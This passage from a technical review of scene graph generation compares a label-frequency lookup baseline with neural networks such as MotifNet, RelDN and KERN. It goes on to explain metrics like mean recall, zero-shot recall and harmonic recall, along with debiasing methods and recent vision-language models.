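In 2021, Han and colleagues removed much of this variation by re-implementing five models in one code base and comparing them with FREQ+OVERLAP on a shared detector. They also measured how often each model named the relation correctly, and how often that model, the baseline, or both did.

| Model | Detection R@50 | Scene graph classification R@50 | Predicate classification R@50 | Relation accuracy | Model or baseline correct |
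|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREQ+OVERLAP | 29.0 | 35.7 | 60.5 | 66.2 | – |
| Message Passing | 29.3 | 33.9 | 57.6 | 63.9 | 70.4 |
| MSDN | 30.0 | 34.4 | 59.6 | 64.8 | 69.4 |
| MotifNet | 30.1 | 35.1 | 61.2 | 65.2 | 69.7 |
| Graph R-CNN | 30.1 | 34.9 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 69.8 |
| RelDN | 32.4 | 35.7 | 60.9 | 66.1 | 69.0 |

Most of the models are roughly level with the baseline on VG150, and none has a higher relation accuracy. RelDN's 3.4-point lead in detection is the only sizable one. Graph R-CNN was 12.4 points ahead of the baseline in predicate classification in its own paper, but 0.6 points behind in this study, whose authors included Jianwei Yang, the first author of *Graph R-CNN*.

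MotifNet's lead in predicate classification also shrank, from 4.6 points in the original paper to 0.7. The baseline scored almost the same both times, so MotifNet must have scored lower. Han and colleagues had stopped the models from revising the detector's labels because revising them lowered scores on Open Images. This disables MotifNet's label decoding, but it can't explain the lower score in predicate classification, where the models are given the true labels. Their version of MotifNet may have been less well trained. MotifNet's advantage over the baseline is therefore less certain than the original results suggest.

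*Graphical Contrastive Losses for Scene Graph Parsing* (Zhang, Shih and colleagues, 2019) presents RelDN, a network trained with added penalties that force a margin between the scores of related and unrelated objects. RelDN also builds on the frequency table. Its documentation, copied on the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms, lists the frequency prior as a default part of the model. In the re-test, RelDN's predictions matched the baseline's 83.6% of the time, more often than any other model's.

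On Open Images, RelDN scored 51.1, the frequency baseline 40.1 and MotifNet 39.5. The score gives recall@50 a weight of 0.2 and two average-precision measures a weight of 0.4 each. RelDN's recall was 2.8 points higher than the baseline's, which accounts for about 0.6 points of its 11-point lead. The rest came from average precision, which the VG150 scores don't measure.

Han and colleagues traced RelDN's advantage over the baseline to its being better at deciding which objects are related, not at naming the relation. When they supplied the true objects, an earlier trained copy of RelDN was 7.5 points ahead of the baseline, but it fell 1.4 points behind when they also supplied the related pairs.

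The VG150 results of Zellers and colleagues show signs of the same pattern. Without the graph constraint, MotifNet led FREQ+OVERLAP by 5.4 points at R@50 in predicate classification, but by only 1.4 when the evaluator supplied the related pairs. Part of that narrowing is a ceiling effect, since both scores were then around 95%.

### Equal accuracy with different errors

A lookup table rivals complex models in recall on VG150, where common relations dominate, when both use the same detector. This result does not extend to Open Images or VrR-VG, and the table still needs object labels from a detector or an annotator.

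The networks may also have learned something beyond the table. Each one correctly names some relations that the table gets wrong, though it gets at least as many wrong that the table gets right. In the re-test by Han and colleagues, MotifNet and the baseline made the same prediction 80.3% of the time. At least one of them was right in 69.7% of cases, 3.5 points more than the baseline alone. For the other models the gain was between 2.8 and 4.2 points. These combined figures are upper limits, because a real system would have to know which of the two answers to trust.

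Some of those extra correct answers may not come from information in the image. Two networks combined do about as well as a network and the table, and message passing with RelDN reaches 71.1%. If two programs chose between "wearing" and "wears" at random, at least one of them would also be right more often than either would be alone.

Neau provides stronger evidence that the image helps, because his network receives only pixels and boxes, while the table receives the true object labels. The network was less accurate overall, but it was right where the table was wrong on 6.9% of the relations in VG150 and 12.8% of those in PSG. The network and the table were based on different annotations, so these cases may partly reflect differences in the annotations.

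## How the finding changed scoring and training

Tang, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training*, called the success of the frequency baseline "promising but embarrassing". They reported its R@100 in scene graph detection as 30.1%, at most 1.5 points below the best networks they cited, and wrote that this result made much more complex models look almost useless. They still thought label statistics were worth keeping, because such statistics rule out nonsense like an apple wearing a hat.

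Some researchers responded by building the frequencies further into their networks, and others tried to remove the frequencies' influence. Both groups needed scores that common relations did not dominate.

### KERN and mean recall

*Knowledge-Embedded Routing Network for Scene Graph Generation* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2019) puts the frequency table inside a message-passing network called KERN. For each pair of detected objects, KERN builds a small graph with nodes for the head, the tail and every relation. The weight of the link between the two objects and a relation node is how often that relation joined those two labels in training. Messages pass along the links in proportion to the weights, so for a man and a horse, the "riding" node exchanges far more with the objects than the "eating" node does. A classifier then predicts the relation from the nodes' final states. A similar graph,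 weighted by how often object classes appear in the same image, helps KERN label the objects.

To test whether the frequencies mattered, the researchers replaced them with uniform weights and retrained KERN. Its average ordinary R@50 and R@100 score over the three settings fell from 44.1 to 40.6. FREQ averages about 40 on the same six scores, so KERN without the frequencies was hardly better than the frequency table alone. The original KERN was only 0.4 points better than MotifNet.

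KERN's advantage was clearer on a new score, mean recall@K (mR@K). Because a few common relations dominate ordinary recall on VG150, mean recall computes recall separately for each relation class and then averages over the classes:

mR@K = (R₁@K + R₂@K + … + R_C@K) / C

Here C is the number of relation classes, 50 in VG150, and R₁@K is the recall on annotations of the first class alone. Suppose a test set has only two classes, with 90 annotations of "on" and 10 of "riding", and two models find the following numbers of them:

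| | "on" found | "riding" found | Recall over all 100 | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 81 of 90 (90%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 82% | 50% |
| Model B | 72 of 90 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 78% | 70% |

Model A scores higher on ordinary recall and Model B on mean recall. (The example pools all annotations, whereas R@K averages over images, but the effect is the same.) On VG150, a program that always answered "on" would have a mean recall of at most 2%. But a class with very few test examples can change mean recall as much as "on" does. Tang and colleagues credit the measure both to Chen's group and to an earlier paper of their own.

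The lookup table might seem bound to do badly here. It did do badly, but so did the networks. Chen and colleagues report these mean recall scores under the graph constraint:

| Model | Predicate classification mR@100 | Average of six mR scores |
|---|---|---|
| Message Passing+ | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| FREQ | 15.8 | 8.9 |
| MotifNet | 14.4 | 9.0 |
| KERN | 19.2 | 11.7 |

On mean recall with the graph constraint, the FREQ lookup table beat MotifNet in predicate classification and matched it overall. Without the constraint, MotifNet did better, averaging 20.6 against 18.3 for FREQ. Mean recall therefore did not overturn the original finding, but it exposed a weakness that FREQ and the networks shared. A later version of MotifNet that Tang and colleagues trained had an R@100 of zero for relations such as "parked on" and "laying on".

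The frequencies also improved KERN's mean recall, presumably because a relation that is rare in the whole dataset can still be common for a particular pair of labels. With uniform weights instead, its average fell from 11.7 to 7.9.

### Triplets that never occur in training

Mean recall gives rare relations equal weight, but a common relation can also join an unusual pair of objects. For example, cup–on–surfboard may never occur in the training images. Zero-shot recall is computed only on such unseen triplets. Lu and colleagues introduced it on their smaller dataset, and Tang and colleagues first reported it on Visual Genome.

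Knyazev, de Vries and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Density-Aware Losses for Novel Compositions in Scene Graph Generation*, used it to study what the frequency table does to a network. They scored predicate classification without the graph constraint:

| Model | R@50 | Zero-shot R@50 |
|---|---|---|
| FREQ | 69.8 | 0.3 |
| Message Passing | 74.8 | 23.3 |
| MotifNet | 80.5 | 11.1 |
| MotifNet with a new training loss | 82.0 | 16.7 |
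| The same, without the frequency term | 82.5 | 26.6 |

FREQ's zero-shot recall is only 0.3%, almost by definition, because its count for an unseen triplet is zero. Message passing, which has no frequency table, recovered twice as many unseen triplets as MotifNet. When the researchers removed the frequency term from the original MotifNet, its zero-shot recall rose from 11% to about 25%, while ordinary recall barely changed. They argue that a network with access to label frequencies can come to rely on them and underuse the image.

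They also proposed a score that covers rare and unseen triplets together. It measures how often the right relation is among a model's top guesses for a pair, weighting each test triplet by 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of times it occurred in training. An unseen triplet therefore counts a hundred times as much as one that occurred 99 times. With five guesses per pair, the weighting widened MotifNet's lead over FREQ from 1.2 points (91.0% to 89.8%) to 20.8 points (51.8% to 31.0%). This is some of the clearest evidence that the networks learn something that isn't in the frequency table, though generalizing between similar labels would also raise this score.

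The new loss in the table corrects a side effect of the usual one, which averages the error over all pairs of objects, including the many without an annotation. If the network trains on one image at a time, each annotated relation has a weight of 1/12 in an image with four objects (12 ordered pairs), but only 1/132 in an image with 12 objects (132 ordered pairs). The network therefore learns little from crowded images, which contain many of the rare triplets. Knyazev and colleagues divided the loss by the share of pairs that have an annotation. If the first image has three annotated relations and the second has six, the weights become 1/3 and 1/6.

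### Subtracting the prediction made without the objects

Tang and colleagues left training alone and changed how a trained network makes its prediction. The network predicts twice. The first prediction is the normal one. For the second, they replace the visual features of the two objects with the average features from the training set, but keep the object labels and the rest of the scene. They then subtract the second set of scores from the first:

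final score = score(features, labels, scene) − score(average features, labels, scene)

In causal inference this difference is the total direct effect, so the method goes by the abbreviation TDE. The second prediction estimates what the network would have answered without seeing these particular objects. With invented scores for a dog on a surfboard, the subtraction might look like this:

| Relation | Normal score | Score with average features | Difference |
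|---|---|---|---|
| on | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| standing on | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| sitting on | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

The normal prediction is "on", but most of that score does not depend on how the dog looks. The dog's straight legs raise the score for "standing on" the most, so that becomes the answer. In the version of MotifNet that adds its sources of evidence together, the label pair contributes equally to both predictions, so its contribution cancels out.

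The method raised MotifNet's mR@100 in predicate classification from 15.8% to 29.1%, and its zero-shot R@100 from 14.5% to 18.2%. Simpler corrections did worse. For example, giving rare relations more weight in training raised mR@100 to 21.9% but cut zero-shot R@100 to 0.9%, so a gain in mean recall can hide a serious loss elsewhere.

It is less clear that the subtraction works, as its designers said, by removing the bias specific to each pair of labels. They also tested a variant that removes only the dataset's general preference for common relations. It reached 29.0% in predicate classification, so nearly all of the gain on that task came from correcting the general preference. The label-specific part mattered more when the network also had to name the objects, with zero-shot R@100 of 4.5% for the full method and 2.0% for the variant.

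### The cost in ordinary recall

Knyazev and colleagues objected that the subtraction makes a network worse at recognizing frequent triplets. In the scene graph detection results they tabulated, it lowered MotifNet's ordinary recall (R@100) from 36.9% to 20.3% and raised its mR@100 only from 6.8% to 9.8%. With their own new loss and no frequency term, MotifNet's R@100 in detection rose from 29.8% to 30.4% and its mR@100 from 5.9% to 7.8%.

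Tang and colleagues had already argued that much of the lost recall is not real error. They looked at the relations for which MotifNet was marked right before the subtraction and wrong after it. Most were common ones such as "on", which the subtraction had turned into more specific labels such as "standing on" or "parked on". They blamed these mismatches on annotators' preference for simple labels and on the method's tendency to choose actions over vague prepositions.

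Chiou (2022) makes a similar argument about the data in *Learning Structured Representations of Visual Scenes*. Annotators write person–on–chair where person–sitting on–chair would also be true, so the informative label is missing more often than the easy one. Chiou sees the problem as which labels annotators leave out, and these omissions are hard to infer from class frequencies alone. The method therefore estimates how likely annotators are to record each relation and corrects the network's scores accordingly.

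Recall can't settle the dispute, because the dog may or may not have been standing when the annotation is "on". Tang and colleagues found some independent evidence in a retrieval test. They used human-written captions to search for the matching image among 1,000 candidates, using only the predicted scene graphs. With the subtraction, the median rank of the right image improved from 155th to 91st. The more specific graphs were evidently better for telling images apart, even if some of the new labels were wrong.

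### Combining the two scores

By 2022, a paper could report a large gain in either recall or mean recall and say little about the drop in the other. Khandelwal and Sigal (2022), in *Iterative Scene Graph Generation*, showed how easy it is to adjust this trade-off. They gave rare relations more weight in the training loss and used two settings to control how much. Changing those settings lowered the same network's R@100 from 32.1% to 28.7% and raised its mR@100 from 8.8% to 18.2%.

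They proposed reporting the harmonic mean of the two scores, which they called harmonic recall:

hR@K = 2 × R@K × mR@K / (R@K + mR@K)

Neau, Baloch and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Visual Commonsense Driven Knowledge Refinements for Scene Graph Generation*, where they call it F1@K. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a model must do well on both to get a high score.

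But this also means that a small gain in mean recall can outweigh a large loss in recall. In detection, the subtraction method raises the score from 11.5 to 13.2, although the network loses 16.6 points of R@100 and gains 3.0 of mR@100. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the lost triplets were errors, which the formula doesn't measure. The formula would also give the FREQ lookup and MotifNet similar scores, 9.3 and 10.2, based on the detection results that Chen and colleagues report at K = 100.

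### Yatskar's method for known biases

Mark Yatskar worked on the general form of this problem in other tasks. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, describe a way to stop a model from learning a shortcut that its designers already know about. They first train a bias-only model, which sees just enough to use the shortcut. For questions about images, it receives only the type of question, such as "What color is", and learns the usual answers. They then train the main model together with it, combining their probabilities p and b:

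combined prediction = softmax(log p + log b)

Only the main model changes during this stage, and it runs alone at test time. Suppose the bias-only model gives "white" a 90% probability and the main model gives "white" and "red" equal probability. The combined prediction is 90% white. If the answer is white, the error is small, so training does little to teach the main model the shortcut. If the answer is red, the error is large, and the main model must learn to use evidence in the image to reduce it.

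MotifNet's formula is similar, with a learned frequency term in place of log b, but MotifNet keeps the term at test time. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* doesn't cite *Neural Motifs* or test any scene graph parsers, so nothing in it suggests that its method was based on the earlier paper.

The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which the usual answers differ between training and test questions. For "What sport" questions, the most common answer is tennis in training and skiing in the test. The simple combination raised accuracy only from 39.2% to 39.9%. Accuracy reached 52.1% when the main model learned how much weight to give the bias-only model on each question, with a penalty to keep that weight from falling to zero. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the test set, which they acknowledge as a caveat and which probably inflates the result.

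As with scene graphs, scores on ordinary data usually fell. On a reading comprehension test with misleading sentences added, the method raised the score from 42.5 to 51.8, but it lowered the score on the unaltered test from 80.6 to 75.9. Clark and colleagues found this unsurprising, since the shortcut helps on data like the training set.

### MotifNet, FREQ and vision-language models in 2025–26

Researchers were still using MotifNet in June 2026, mostly as an older model to compare newer ones against. Neau, Baloch and colleagues used it as one of three base networks on PSG, the dataset with 56 relations. With the same object detector, MotifNet scored 32.1% on R@100 and 13.6% on mR@100, while REACT++, a recent network, scored 40.2% and 26.9%.

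Their method corrects a network's output using regularities in the training annotations. One rule allows a vehicle only one driver, and another requires the boxes of a person and a cup to overlap if the person is holding it. The rules raised MotifNet's F1, averaged over three values of K, from 17.8 to 18.2, so statistics from the training labels can still improve trained networks a little, eight years after *Neural Motifs*. In one image, the rules changed the relation between several passengers and a train from "driving" to "sitting on". The change was correct but did not increase recall, because no annotator had labeled those relations.

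It is unclear how often new papers still report FREQ as a competing model. In 2022, Khandelwal and Sigal included a frequency baseline in a comparison on Action Genome, a dataset of annotated video frames. The baseline's R@50 was 24.9%, close to the 25.5% to 26.2% of four older networks, including message passing and RelDN. Their own network reached 36.5%, although with a different detector. In 2026, Neau still used a frequency table in *RelateAnything*, but to measure how predictable datasets are rather than as a competing model.

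Many recent systems use vision-language models, which take an image and text and write out the graph as text. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *SGG-R3*, compare several of them with older networks on VG150, in scene graph detection with K = 100:

| Model | Recall | Mean recall | Zero-shot recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotifNet | 30.3 | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| DSGG, a network without a language model | 38.5 | 17.3 | 3.9 |
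| OwSGG, 72 billion parameters | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| R1-SGG, 7 billion parameters | 27.6 | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| SGG-R3, 3 billion parameters | 36.0 | 14.8 | 6.1 |

*Open World Scene Graph Generation using Vision Language Models* (2025) describes OwSGG, which gives a general model the image and a pair of objects and asks for the relation. OwSGG's recall is far below the 27.6% that FREQ gets in the same setting, probably partly because it misses objects. Feng and colleagues found that another general model, with 32 billion parameters, located only 24.8% of VG150's annotated objects without further training. A model that has not trained on VG150 also hasn't learned which relations the dataset's annotators tend to record. On PSG, OwSGG again had lower recall than MotifNet (14.0% against 22.0%), but it had higher mean recall (13.7% against 9.1%).

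Training on the annotations closes most of the gap. *Compile Scene Graphs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced R1-SGG, which rewards a model mainly for triplets that exactly match the annotated ones. SGG-R3 is similar but gives larger rewards for rare relations and adds training relations that another model generated to fill gaps in the annotations. Reinforcement learning raised SGG-R3's recall from 17.5% to 36.0%. Some of that gain may come from matching the annotators' habits more closely, since the rewards are based on the same kind of labels as the test.

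Small commercial models also do poorly at writing graphs without special training. *SceneGraphVLM* (2026), which studies video, reports relation F1 scores of 0.117 for Gemini-3-flash and 0.038 for GPT-5.4-mini under strict matching, on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores cannot be compared with recall on VG150. None of these papers tests the strongest current commercial models on VG150, so it is unknown whether one would beat the lookup table without training on that dataset.
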